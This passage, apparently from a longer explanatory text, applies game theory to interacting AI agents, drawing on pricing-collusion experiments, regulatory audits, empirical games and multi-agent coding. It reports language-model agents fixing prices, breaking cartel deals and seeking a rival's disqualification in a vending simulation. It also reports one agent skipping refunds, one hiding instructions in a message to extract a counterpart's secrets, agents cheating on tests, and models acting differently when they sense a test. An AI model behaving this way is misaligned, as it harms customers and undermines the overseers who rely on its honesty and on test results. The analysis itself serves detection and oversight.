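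Repetition can also make the covariance test for coordination misleading. Suppose that on half of the servers both agents use grim trigger and hold back, while on the other half both always grab. Across servers, the covariance between the agents' choices is 0.5 − 0.25 = +0.25, which indicates coordination. This is correct for the plans, whose interaction effect is 1 − (−4) = 5, but the interaction effect for a single hour is −1. An analyst who applies the test to agents with memories should therefore report that the result may describe the agents' plans rather than the hourly game.

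Repetition can, however, help show whether R exceeds P, because the formula above contains R − P. Choices in single rounds can't show this. Take the deadlock from earlier, with T = 2.5, R = 0.5, P = 1 and S = 0. It has the same hourly g and l as the prisoner's dilemma, but over four hours its g rises to 2 + 3 × 0.5 = 3.5, so the agents have even more reason to grab. An operator could tell the agents that another hour is unlikely, later tell them that it is very likely, and compare their choices. If they hold back more in the second case, they probably expect to do better when both hold back than when both grab. This evidence is only suggestive, because a prompt about a long relationship might make a model more polite for reasons unrelated to its payoffs.

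### Working out an agent's strategy from its history

To predict what follows when one agent grabs, the analyst needs to know the rule each agent uses to choose based on earlier rounds. Besides grim trigger, two rules appear often in this literature. Under tit-for-tat, an agent starts by holding back and then copies the other agent's last choice. Under win-stay, lose-shift, an agent repeats its own last choice if it earned T or R, and switches if it earned P or S.

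Dal Bó and Fréchette's method for estimating how common each rule is starts from a list of candidates. It assumes that an agent follows one of them but does the opposite in a fraction e of hours. The probability of one agent's history under one rule is

(1 − e)^(hours that fit the rule) × e^(hours that don't).

The analyst averages this over the rules, weighting each rule by its share of the population. The analyst then finds the shares and the value of e that make all the histories together most likely.

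Suppose B grabs only in hour 5 of 10, and A grabs only in hour 6. With e = 5%, the candidates compare as follows:

| Rule for A | Hours that fit | Probability of A's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 10 | 0.60 |
| Always hold back | 9 | 0.03 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 9 | 0.03 |
| Grim trigger | 6 | 0.000005 |
| Always grab | 1 | Practically zero |

If the five rules were equally common at the start, tit-for-tat now has a probability of about 90%. All the evidence comes from what A did after B's one grab. If neither A nor B had ever grabbed, the first four rules would fit perfectly, and we could learn only their combined share from the log.

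Two agents on tit-for-tat can recover from an accidental grab if one of them happens to hold back, but two on grim trigger can't recover at all. If each agent on grim trigger grabs by mistake in 1% of hours, the chance that cooperation ends within 50 hours is about 63%. The operator can find out which rule an agent uses by making its partner grab once, in a randomly chosen hour, and watching the agent for the next ten hours.

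A trained classifier is the main alternative. Huynh and colleagues simulated players that followed one of four rules (always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, and win-stay, lose-shift), sometimes with 5% random errors, and trained several programs to recognise the rule. The best, a neural network that reads the moves in order, identified the rule correctly about 94% of the time on the data with errors. They then applied it to language models in ten-round prisoner's dilemmas and kept only the classifications made with more than 90% confidence.

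GPT-4o was classified as 34% win-stay, lose-shift, 26% always cooperate and 10% always defect. Llama 3.1 405B was 47% win-stay, lose-shift, while Mistral Large was spread fairly evenly over all four rules. These figures need care, partly because the models are old. Short histories also often fit several rules, and Huynh and colleagues gave such a history every label that fitted, so a game in which both players always cooperated would count towards three rules. The 94% also applies to simulated players that did follow one of the four rules. A language model may follow none of them, and the four didn't include grim trigger.

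### Prices as a repeated game

Sellers set prices often and in public, so they leave unusually good records of repeated play. As in the first section's example of two sellers, "holding back" means keeping the price high.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, studied a market whose payoffs we can calculate. Two sellers offer similar products that each cost 1 to supply. If both charge p, each one's share of potential customers is x/(2x + 1), where x = e^((2 − p)/0.25). A seller that undercuts takes some of its rival's customers and also attracts people who would otherwise have bought nothing. In a single round the equilibrium price is about 1.47, while a monopolist that owned both sellers would charge about 1.93. Profits per period, with 100 potential customers, are:

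| | B charges 1.93 | B charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| A charges 1.93 | 33.7, 33.7 | 11.8, 36.8 |
| A charges 1.47 | 36.8, 11.8 | 22.3, 22.3 |

With these two prices, the sellers are in a prisoner's dilemma, with g at about 3 and l at about 10.5. A seller free to choose any price could earn even more, 41.2, by charging 1.66 while its rival charges 1.93. But if the rival would respond by charging 1.47 forever, undercutting is profitable only if the chance of another period is below about 39%. Sellers that change prices every day can therefore sustain high prices quite easily if each believes the other would retaliate.

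Fish and colleagues had GPT-4 set each seller's price for 300 periods and told it to maximise long-run profit. The agents couldn't communicate, and the prompts didn't suggest colluding. The researchers ran each of two prompts 21 times. One mostly repeated the aim of long-run profit, and the other added that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. Both led to prices above the one-round equilibrium, but prices were much higher under the profit-focused prompt, with total profits close to a monopolist's. The main result held when they repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2.

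The users' choice of prompt may itself be a game. When an agent with the undercutting prompt competed against one with the profit-focused prompt, it charged less and earned more than its rival. If it also earned more than agents did when both had the profit-focused prompt, either user would gain by switching to the undercutting prompt while the other kept the profit-focused one.

### Telling competition from collusion

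Economists have several tests for whether high prices reflect competition. The oldest kind, a test of conduct, asks what behaviour would explain a seller's markup (its price minus its cost). In the market above, suppose a seller counts each unit of its rival's profit as worth κ of its own. If s is each seller's share of the potential customers, its best markup is

0.25 / (1 − s × (1 + κ)).

Competition corresponds to κ = 0 and joint profit maximisation to κ = 1. If both sellers charge 1.80, s is about 0.41 and the markup is 0.80, so κ ≈ 0.68. The sellers price as if each cared a good deal about the other's profit, but the test can't show whether this comes from concern for each other, fear of retaliation or a bad pricing rule.

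The result also depends heavily on cost. If the true cost were 1.38 instead of 1, a price of 1.80 would reflect ordinary competition. An outside regulator may have trouble ruling out the higher cost, but a firm that runs its own pricing agents usually knows its costs.

Another test is how a seller responds to a rival's price cut. In the experiment by Fish and colleagues, when a rival's price was lower by 1, an agent with the profit-focused prompt charged about 0.10 less in the next period, while an agent with the undercutting prompt charged about 0.02 less. Fish and colleagues read this as consistent with agents rewarding and punishing rivals more strongly under the profit-focused prompt. The difference between the prompts has a standard error of about 0.05, so it could be due to chance.

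A more serious difficulty is that competitive sellers also follow price cuts. In this market, a seller that always set the most profitable price given its rival's last price would cut by about 0.4 for each 1 the rival cut. Both groups of agents reacted much less than that. It would be stronger evidence of punishment if a seller cut below its most profitable price, giving up profit now to hurt its rival.

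Fish and colleagues have better evidence that the agents feared a price war. They reset finished runs to an early period, replaced an agent's written plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it set the price again. Prices rose by an average of 0.039 across 3,024 such changes, and fell by an average of 0.038 across 4,032 changes that used sentences about undercutting instead. Each change also erased the agent's other notes, but that can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions. Both effects were less than a twentieth of a monopolist's markup, so fear of price wars is probably only part of the explanation.

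### Audits based on regret

The previous section used an assumption about regret to estimate payoffs. A regulator can also treat high regret as a warning sign, since a seller that keeps passing up profitable price cuts may be colluding. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) designed an audit based on this idea in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*.

Their measure is *calibrated* regret. For each price the seller charged, the auditor calculates how much more the seller would have earned by switching to the best single alternative in all the periods when it charged that price. Ordinary regret allows only one alternative price for the whole log. If both sellers in the example always charge 1.93, each earns 33.7 per period but could have earned 41.2, so its calibrated regret is about 7.5 per period. If both always charge the one-round equilibrium price, calibrated regret is zero.

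The auditor usually doesn't know the seller's cost, so the auditor errs in the seller's favor by using the lowest regret that any plausible cost would produce. A seller should fail with high probability if this regret is at least twice the audit's threshold. Sellers can keep using any good pricing algorithm, as long as they adapt it to collect the data the audit needs.

An audit that gives sellers the benefit of the doubt about their costs can miss monopoly pricing. If a seller's cost were 1.53, its most profitable reply to a rival charging 1.93 would be to charge 1.93 too. So if the auditor can't rule out a cost of 1.53, two sellers whose true cost is 1 can charge the monopoly price of 1.93 and pass. Experiments in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) confirm that a regulator who knows very little about a seller's cost may be unable to detect prices above the competitive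 level. The refined audit does relax an awkward requirement of the original, which could examine only algorithms that had some chance of choosing every possible price.

An audit of prices can also miss collusion in which firms divide markets among themselves. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which firms run by language models, with memory but no direct communication, did this across several product markets. The firms' choices differ because they are cooperating, so an analyst who looks only for matching behaviour would miss the collusion.

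### Evidence from real markets

The best-known field study concerns German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu did not know which stations had adopted it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. Stations that adopt the software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits, so they used adoption decisions at brand headquarters to help isolate its effect.

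According to the 2020 working-paper version, adopting the software raised margins by about 9% on average, but only at stations with local competitors. In areas with exactly two stations, margins didn't change if one adopted it and rose by 28% if both did. If margins rose only because the software predicted demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too. The increase also took about a year to appear, which is consistent with the algorithms gradually learning not to undercut each other. This is good evidence that the software weakened competition, but weaker evidence of how it did so, because the study had no access to the algorithms.

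More recent field evidence is broader but less specific. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Adams, Fang, Liu and Wang, which found that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. The share of pricing jobs that involve AI has risen more than tenfold since 2010. Faster markup growth doesn't establish collusion, since a firm could also raise its markup by cutting costs or by charging more to customers willing to pay more. Firms have also begun to use language models for pricing. Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted generative AI pricing tools.

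### High prices without threats or agreement

High prices can also arise without retaliation, as *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) proves. One seller adopts a learning algorithm with low ordinary regret, and the other then chooses prices that do well against it. The second seller can keep drawing its prices from a fixed set of high ones, without ever reacting to its rival. The learner does best by charging slightly less, and both end up with prices close to a monopolist's. Neither seller threatens the other, and the learner would pass an audit of ordinary regret. This is one reason to prefer calibrated regret, which the refined audit paper argues is essential to exclude more algorithms of this kind.

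Some of the behaviour in the language-model experiments also looks more like habit than strategy. With the profit-focused prompt, agents sometimes charged more than a monopolist would. A cartel has no reason to do that, because both members would earn more at a lower price.

Whether high prices count as collusion depends on the definition. Fish and colleagues use a broad one, which covers learning algorithms that produce prices above the competitive level without any human having designed them to. US federal law is narrower. According to Perkins Coie's *Algorithmic Price-Fixing*, tacit collusion alone is generally not actionable, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement. For an analyst, the cause of the high prices matters because it affects the remedy. Making it harder for sellers to monitor each other may help if threats sustain the prices, but probably won't if the prices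 come from a habit or a prompt.

### A worked case: the $2.15 price floor

In Vending-Bench Arena, by contrast, the agents make explicit agreements. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built this simulation, in which each model runs a vending machine for a simulated year and competes with other machines at the same location.

Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 played a game, made public in July 2026, in which they could email one another under human names. According to a TechCrunch article quoted by Reece (2026), all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14.

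Сизов (2026) reports in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, written for a Ukrainian news site, that Opus's water sales then fell to zero overnight. Opus accused Sol of manipulation but decided not to report it, reasoning that undercutting was competition, not fraud. When Opus then matched the $2.14 price, Sol complained to the simulated management, which never intervened in anything, and asked it to penalise or disqualify Opus.

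The fall to zero suggests that nearly all buyers went to the cheapest machine. If we assume that all of them did, and that machines with equal prices shared buyers equally, the profits per buyer on a given day are:

| Situation | Profit per buyer |
|---|---|
| All three charge $2.15 | 21.7 cents each |
| One charges $2.14, two charge $2.15 | 64 cents for the one, nothing for the others |
| All three charge $2.14 | 21.3 cents each |
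| All three charge $1.50 | Nothing |

For a single day this is barely a prisoner's dilemma, since R exceeds P by only a third of a cent. Whether repetition could sustain the floor depends on how the others respond to an undercutter, who gains about 42 cents per buyer on the first day. If its rivals merely match $2.14 from then on, it takes 127 days to lose that gain. If they cut their prices to cost instead, it takes two. Opus only matched the price, which was milder than even the most profitable reply for that day, charging $2.13 and taking every buyer. One reply isn't enough to identify a strategy, but this one did little to punish Sol for undercutting.

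The game also depends on the models' exact goal. Andon Labs describes it as making as much money as possible, Сизов as making more than the other models. Suppose a model cares only about its lead over the average of its two rivals. That lead is zero whether all three charge $2.15 or $2.14, so R equals P, the floor is worthless to the model, and it can gain from the agreement only by breaking it. Anyone classifying this game would need to read the prompt.

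The email proposing the price floor could easily have been mistaken for an attempt at coordination. Only the next price in the log showed that it wasn't one, which is a good reason to code messages and actions separately.

Like Sol, Opus broke the agreement, since it went below the floor when it matched $2.14. The published balances can be misleading in a payoff table for this game. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives $11,182 as Opus 5's average balance in the competition, but that is its result when running a machine alone.

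Andon Labs' own posts show how much cartel behaviour varies between models:

- Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. If the two models had the same underlying rate, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in ten.
- In five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed collusion. Opus 4.8 accepted some proposals, and GPT-5.5 accepted none.
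- Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

Opus 5.5 faced different rivals, which may explain part of the change. Still, the thirty rejections suggest that it had the opportunity to fix prices. The gains from doing so were presumably much the same for both versions, so the difference lies in the agents' conduct rather than in the game. An operator who inferred from Opus 5.5's restraint that the game was "harmony" could badly mispredict how the next model would behave.

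The models' stated principles poorly predicted their behavior. In one run, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", and later considered proposing it to a rival as "market stabilization". It also reasoned that it could skip refunds because the customers were part of the simulation. A model that gives less weight to harm to simulated customers may behave better with real ones, so the Arena's cartel rates are weak evidence about how often the same models would collude in a real market.

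## Rerunning the system and measuring payoffs directly

An operator who can rerun the agents can set their choices and measure the payoffs, rather than infer them from a log of whatever the agents happened to do. For example, the operator could save the state of the test server, make both agents hold back for an hour, restore the saved state, and make both grab for the next hour. Apart from randomness in the models and the server, the two hours differ only in what the agents did.

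An operator can erase an agent's memory, change one line of its prompt, and run fifty copies of the server at once. Economists can't do this with firms or people. A petrol station can't go through the same week twice, once with pricing software and once without, and people remember the last game they played.

### Building an empirical game

An empirical game is a payoff table that an analyst fills in by running or simulating a system under different combinations of strategies. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, survey more than twenty years of work with this method. A strategy can be a single action, such as grabbing, or a whole program that decides when to grab. The analyst works in a loop:

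1. Choose a few strategies.
2. Run every combination of them many times.
3. Average each player's outcomes and enter the averages in a table.
4. Solve the table, usually by finding its equilibria.
5. Look for a new strategy that would earn more against an equilibrium. If there is one, add it and return to step 2.

Suppose the operator of the test server starts with holding back and grabbing, and the averages match the original prisoner's dilemma, where the only equilibrium is that both agents grab. The operator then tries a third strategy, in which an agent checks the load every minute and launches tests only when there is room. Against an agent that grabs, this "gap-filling" completes 2 runs, where grabbing would complete 1, so it goes into the table:

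| A's average runs | B holds back | B grabs | B fills gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| A grabs | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| A fills gaps | 4 | 2 | 3.5 |

Now the only equilibrium is for both agents to fill gaps, and each completes 3.5 runs. With gap-filling as the cooperative choice and grabbing as the alternative, g = −0.5 and l = −1, so the game is harmony. The operator may not need a quota, only a better way for the agents to share. This is plausible on real machines, since staggering the commands also worked best in Zou and colleagues' experiment.

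Measured payoffs always contain some error, so it helps to report how far each outcome is from being an equilibrium. Wellman and colleagues measure this distance by regret, which here means the most any player could gain by changing its strategy alone. "Both grab" has a regret of zero in the original table, but when gap-filling is available, its regret is 1 run.

The number of strategy combinations grows quickly. Ten agents with three strategies each have 59,049 possible combinations. If the agents are interchangeable, only the number of agents using each strategy matters, which leaves 66 combinations.

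Much of the early work studied trading competitions, where different research groups wrote the competing programs and nobody knew in advance how they would interact. Wellman and colleagues report that an empirical game helped explain why the programs in a 2003 supply-chain tournament were prone to ruinous price cutting.

### Telling a dilemma from deadlock

Rerunning the system can distinguish a prisoner's dilemma from deadlock when the agents' choices alone can't, because the operator can measure both R and P. If the agents average 3 runs each when both hold back (R) and 1 when both grab (P), the game on the test server is a prisoner's dilemma. If they average 0.5 and 1, it is deadlock. If the agents never both hold back on their own, the operator can make them do so.

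The operator should enforce the choice with a quota or a script where possible. If the operator only tells an agent to hold back, the agent might ignore the instruction, or it might hold back but also work more slowly, which would lower R for a reason unrelated to the server.

The same runs can fill two payoff tables, one for the agents and one for their users. The two tables may describe different games, as in the earlier example of users who needed only three runs an hour. An operator who recorded only completed runs would miss the difference.

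### How many runs each cell needs

Suppose the number of runs an agent completes varies from hour to hour with a standard deviation of 2, and the operator wants to know whether T differs from R. With n hours in each cell, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

2 × √(2/n).

For the result to be significant at the 5% level, the measured difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors. The measured difference will sometimes fall below the true one, so an 80% chance of a significant result requires a true difference of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. If the true difference is 0.4 runs, or 0.2 standard deviations, then

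n = 2 × (2.8/0.2)² = 392.

So the operator needs about 390 runs per cell. With half as many, the chance of detecting the difference would be only about 50%.

| True difference, in standard deviations | Runs per cell |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 392 |
| 0.5 | 63 |
| 1 | 16 |

An hour in which one agent grabs and the other holds back supplies both T and S, so two interchangeable agents need three cells. At 392 one-hour runs per cell, that is 1,176 hours, which fifty copies of the server could finish in about a day. Testing g, l and R − P together while keeping the overall risk of a false positive at 5% would raise the requirement to about 520 runs per cell.

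The operator can reduce these numbers a lot by starting one run of each kind from every saved state, because differences in workload then largely cancel out. With a correlation of 0.75 between the paired outcomes, 98 pairs are enough instead of 392. The saved states should come from many different hours, because the operator would learn little about other hours from 400 reruns of a single one.

### What reruns of language-model agents have found

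*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a version of this approach with groups of up to 256 agents. The researchers asked three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) to write a strategy for a repeated game and then turn it into a short program. In half of the prompts they asked for a selfish strategy, and in the other half for one that served the group. The models wrote 9,216 programs, which the researchers could run against each other without calling the models again.

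Each of the three games lasted 20 rounds. In the public goods game, players equally shared twice the total they had contributed. In the collective risk game, everyone received a benefit if at least half of the players contributed. In the third game, players harvested a shared resource that could run out.

The researchers then simulated 512 users, each with a model and an attitude (selfish or collective). Users compared results with randomly chosen peers and tended to copy those who earned more. After 2,000 rounds of copying, the outcomes depended heavily on group size. Below, 0% is the worst possible total payoff in a game and 100% is the best.

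| Game | Payoff, groups of 4 | Payoff, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups do better because some of them happen to consist entirely of cooperative agents, whose success others then copy. In the public goods game, the incentives also change with group size. A player that keeps its unit gains 1 and loses its share of the doubled contribution, 2/n, where n is the size of the group. The net gain is 0.5 in a group of four and 0.97 in a group of 64. Both are many-player prisoner's dilemmas, but the temptation to defect is nearly twice as large in the bigger group, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the number of players from the effect of the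 incentives.

The simulation is better evidence of where imitation could lead than of how fast users would get there. It assumes users know what their peers earn and can switch freely, and its results depended on how strongly users favoured higher earners. The agents also couldn't communicate or identify one another, which rules out most of the ways real groups sustain cooperation.

In Project Swap, its book-trading experiment, Anthropic reran every trading floor dozens of times with language models making the trades. It varied the models and their instructions, and found that the model affected an agent's negotiating results more than the agent's instructions did. According to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese report based on a Financial Times article, agents told to be tough did slightly better. Some of the more cooperative agents accepted books their users ranked lower so that everyone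 could take one home.

In the earlier Project Deal, Anthropic ran four parallel copies of its office marketplace. In two of them, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Participants with Opus completed about two more deals on average. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect. Aggressive sellers did get about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set in their interviews. Such differences were hard to avoid because participants chose their own instructions. Project Swap's reruns are stronger evidence about the effect of instructions because Anthropic changed the instructions itself.

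Instructions can still matter a lot, though telling an agent which goal to pursue probably has a much larger effect than telling it how hard to bargain. In the public goods game, Claude Haiku 4.5's programs cooperated 68% of the time when the prompt asked for a collective strategy and 8% when it asked for a selfish one, averaged over every possible history of a short game. The corresponding figures were 67% and 9% for GPT-5.4 Mini, and 39% and 14% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

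Project Deal's prices also suggest a game between users. Suppose the stronger model costs an extra $1 per deal, and the price effects for buyers and sellers simply add up. Compared with a deal in which both use Haiku, the payoffs in dollars are (seller first):

| | Buyer uses Haiku | Buyer uses Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Seller uses Haiku | 0, 0 | −2.45, 1.45 |
| Seller uses Opus | 1.68, −2.68 | −0.77, −1.23 |

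This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both users pay for the better model and end up worse off than if neither had. But the table leaves out the extra deals that Opus agents made. If nobody would otherwise have made these deals, users might be better off when everyone upgrades, and the game would be deadlock. If Opus agents took them from Haiku agents, it would still be a dilemma. A market with only Haiku agents would help most in telling these two cases apart, but Anthropic ran only two all-Opus markets and two mixed ones.

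Users are also harder to rerun than agents. Of the 28 participants who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time. If 61% of people do prefer the stronger model's results, Anthropic would need about 170 participants to detect that preference reliably, however many times it reran the agents.

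### Experiments on a live system

If no realistic copy of the system exists, the operator can make small random changes to the real one. For example, a coin toss each hour could decide whether A is charged a fee equivalent to half a run for grabbing. With g = 2, l = 1 and the same noise as in earlier examples, the fee would lower A's rate of grabbing from about 77% to 67%, provided B's behaviour didn't change. Detecting this would take roughly 320 hours with the fee and 320 without. Halving the fee would disturb users less but take about four times as many hours.

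The main difficulty is interference, where a change to one agent's rules also affects the agents used for comparison. Suppose both agents in the prisoner's dilemma grab, and the operator limits A but not B. A's payoff falls from 1 run to 0, while B's rises from 1 to 5. Comparing the two suggests that the limit reduces an agent's payoff by 5 runs. But limiting both agents would raise each one's payoff from 1 run to 3.

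The solution is to randomise whole servers instead of agents. The operator can limit nobody on some servers, one agent on others and both on the rest, which also fills in the whole payoff table. This reduces the effective sample size, because 200 agents paired on 100 servers provide only 100 independent units. The servers must also be separate. If users respond to a limit by moving their work to an unlimited server, the comparison is wrong again. Agents with long memories cause a similar problem over time, since a limit in one hour may change what they do in the next.

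Project Deal's mixed markets had interference of this kind. An Opus agent's advantage came partly at the expense of the Haiku agents it traded with, so that advantage doesn't predict how much everyone would gain from an upgrade.

### Designing games that reveal alliances

Two agents that secretly share a payoff should count as one player, but a log may not show this. Xu, Feng and Fang (2025), in *Deviate or Not*, design games that expose such alliances. In their basic game, agent D can give up 1 unit so that agent A gains 2. D refuses if it is self-interested, but accepts if it shares rewards with A, because their total rises by 1.

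Testing every pair separately would be slow, so Xu, Feng and Fang combine many of these offers in each round. They assume that the operator sees only whether an agent accepted any of them. Suppose there are four agents, with A secretly allied with D, and B with C. In the first round, each agent can make the sacrifice for any agent earlier in the alphabet. C and D accept, so each has an ally among the earlier agents. In the second round, the operator lets C and D make the sacrifice only for A. D accepts, so its ally is A. C refuses, so its ally must be B.

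Each further round halves the list of possible allies, so the number of rounds grows slowly with the number of agents. With sixteen agents, an operator who can design any game needs at most 6 rounds. An operator who can only run auctions needs at most 21 if the largest alliance has three members. An operator who can see exactly which offers each agent accepts needs only one round. Halving is useful when the operator sees less, as when a ride-sharing platform sees that a driver has logged off but not whom this was meant to help.

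The method assumes that agents are rational, which language models may not be. An agent that values others' runs more than half as much as its own would make the sacrifice for anyone, so it would appear to be allied with everyone. One way to check for this is to include an agent from an unrelated system, which couldn't be anyone's ally. An agent that gives the wrong answer 10% of the time also has only a 53% chance of answering correctly in all six rounds. Repeating each round five times and taking the majority answer raises this to about 95%, if the mistakes are independent. Xu and colleagues also consider only what agents gain within each game, but allies that recognised the test might hide their alliance by refusing the offers.

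### Where reruns can mislead

A simulator may leave out something that matters in the real system. Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, planted an approved cheat in a code repository and ran Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, on it 200 times. No run copied the cheat, and none removed it. In Vaid's experiments, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat. Chance can't explain the gap, since 0 in 200 makes a true rate above about 1.5% unlikely. Mawer attributes the gap to the rules for accepting work, but the choice of model could also explain it, because Claude Opus 5.5 didn't copy the cheat in Vaid's experiments either. A simulator's designer might easily have changed or left out either detail, which could have reversed the result.

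The operator can check a simulator against the live log. If both agents grab in most live hours and complete 1 run each, the simulator should give about the same figure for that cell. If it doesn't, the operator should fix the simulator before using it for anything else. A match is reassuring, but it doesn't guarantee that the simulator's figures are right for cells missing from the log.

Agents may also behave differently when they detect a test. According to the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), awareness of being tested seemed to shape a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5. The post criticises Anthropic for not reporting how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. An analyst needs to know both, because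 the effect could be large. For example, an agent that normally grabs in 77% of hours, but never when it suspects a test, would grab in only 44% of test hours if it were suspicious in 43% of them. However, audits present agents with unusual situations, so ordinary test-server work may arouse less suspicion.

If agents can tell they are being tested, that is a much smaller problem for measuring payoffs than for predicting what the agents will choose. If a script makes both agents grab, the server slows down by the same amount whether or not they believe they are in a test. It therefore makes sense to measure payoffs with scripted choices in a copy of the system, and to study the agents' own choices in live experiments. If the operator has to study choices in a copy, it helps to build the tasks from real logs, vary the signs that might reveal the test, and check whether behaviour changes.

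The results also depend on which strategies the analyst includes. In the earlier game with flooding, "both grab" is the only equilibrium if we leave flooding out. Flooding earns nothing against an agent that grabs. An analyst who adds only strategies that beat the current equilibrium would therefore stop there and miss the two equilibria in which one agent floods the server. It is safer to test a new strategy against every strategy in the table, and to describe any equilibrium as holding only among the strategies tried.

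Letting the agents devise their own strategies can reveal some that few analysts would think to list alongside "tough" and "cooperative". 凤凰网 describes a study by Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School, with more than 180,000 negotiations between agents. In one, an agent hid instructions in a message to try to make its counterpart reveal private information.

A model update can change the agents' choices or the payoffs. In the public goods game, groups of only selfish Gemini programs did fairly well, while groups of only selfish GPT programs earned nearly the lowest possible total. Suppose a new model on the test server writes tests that need much less memory, so two agents that both grab now complete 4 runs each instead of 1. If T, R and S stay the same, the prisoner's dilemma has become deadlock, and a quota that used to help both agents now leaves each with one run fewer.

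The operator doesn't have to repeat the whole study after every update. If the table has three strategies, the operator can add the new model as a fourth and run only the four new combinations, because the results for the six old ones remain valid if the server hasn't changed. Checking only R and P takes even fewer runs. If R and P differ by a full standard deviation, as they did in the original dilemma, 16 runs of each kind are enough.

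## Applying the procedure to documented groups of agents

Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, and Anthropic have each published a detailed account of agents interfering with one another. The accounts cover enough of the players, choices and outcomes to try the procedure, but neither has enough detail to identify the game.

### Cursor's coding agents

*Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) describes several attempts to get many agents to work on one project. In the first, the agents had equal status and shared a coordination file. Each agent read the file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. To prevent two agents from claiming the same task, an agent had to lock the file before changing it, and the others had to wait until it released the lock. Twenty agents slowed to the throughput of two or three.

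Lin then removed the lock. Agents could read the file freely, and a change failed only if another agent had altered the file since it was read. This was more robust, but the agents now avoided difficult tasks, made small, safe changes, and went long periods without progress.

Finally, Lin separated the roles. Planners created tasks, workers completed them without coordinating with each other, and a judge decided after each cycle whether to continue. This solved most of the coordination problems, and the agents then built a web browser. Willison (2026), in a blog entry also called *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, ran the browser within days of its announcement and found that pages were legible but had obvious glitches.

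The players are the individual agents, which all worked for one operator. In the first stage they could release the lock promptly or hold it, and in the second they could take a hard task or an easy one. Their payoffs are less clear because Lin's posts include only fragments of the prompts, but progress on the project is a reasonable guess.

### Was the queue for the lock a game?

Suppose an agent working alone holds the lock for a fraction f of the time it spends on each task. Since only one agent can hold the lock at a time, a group of any size can work at most 1/f times as fast as one agent. If the lock was the only bottleneck, a throughput equal to that of two or three agents means f was between a third and a half. Claiming a task should take a far smaller fraction of the time.

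In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes agents that forgot to release locks and tried to take locks they already held. This looks more like a set of mistakes than a strategy, because it gained the agents nothing. Lin adds that more prompting didn't help. If agents held on to the lock to avoid queuing again, they may have been in a many-player prisoner's dilemma.

The log could distinguish the two explanations. An agent that wants to avoid queuing again should hold the lock longer when more agents are waiting, whereas a forgetful agent should hold it about equally long either way.

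### Why did the agents avoid hard tasks?

At least three interpretations fit the second stage. Let E be an agent's payoff from an easy task, and H(x) its payoff from a hard task when x other agents are working on the same code. For the volunteer's dilemma, let b be the benefit to every agent if any agent completes the hard task, and c the payoff an agent gives up by doing it.

| Reading | Payoffs it requires | Who should take the hard task |
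|---|---|---|
| Congestion | H(0) > E, but H(x) < E when x is large | Some agents, until the code gets crowded |
| Volunteer's dilemma | b > c > 0 | One agent, or each agent with some probability |
| Habit | None | Nobody, even when the task is worth taking |

Lin writes that the agents "avoided contention and conflict", which suggests a congestion game. But if no agent took on a big task, the code for those tasks should have been uncrowded, and an agent that moved there would have gained H(0) − E. Everyone staying away is therefore not an equilibrium of a congestion game. Congestion could explain the behavior only if the agents overestimated the crowding, perhaps because of earlier collisions.

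Agents with a shared goal can be in a volunteer's dilemma. For example, two agents might both care only about total progress, where the hard task adds b and each attempt subtracts c. If the other agent is already doing the task, declining raises progress by c, so g = c. If it isn't, declining lowers progress by b − c, so l = c − b. Two selfish agents would have the same g and l.

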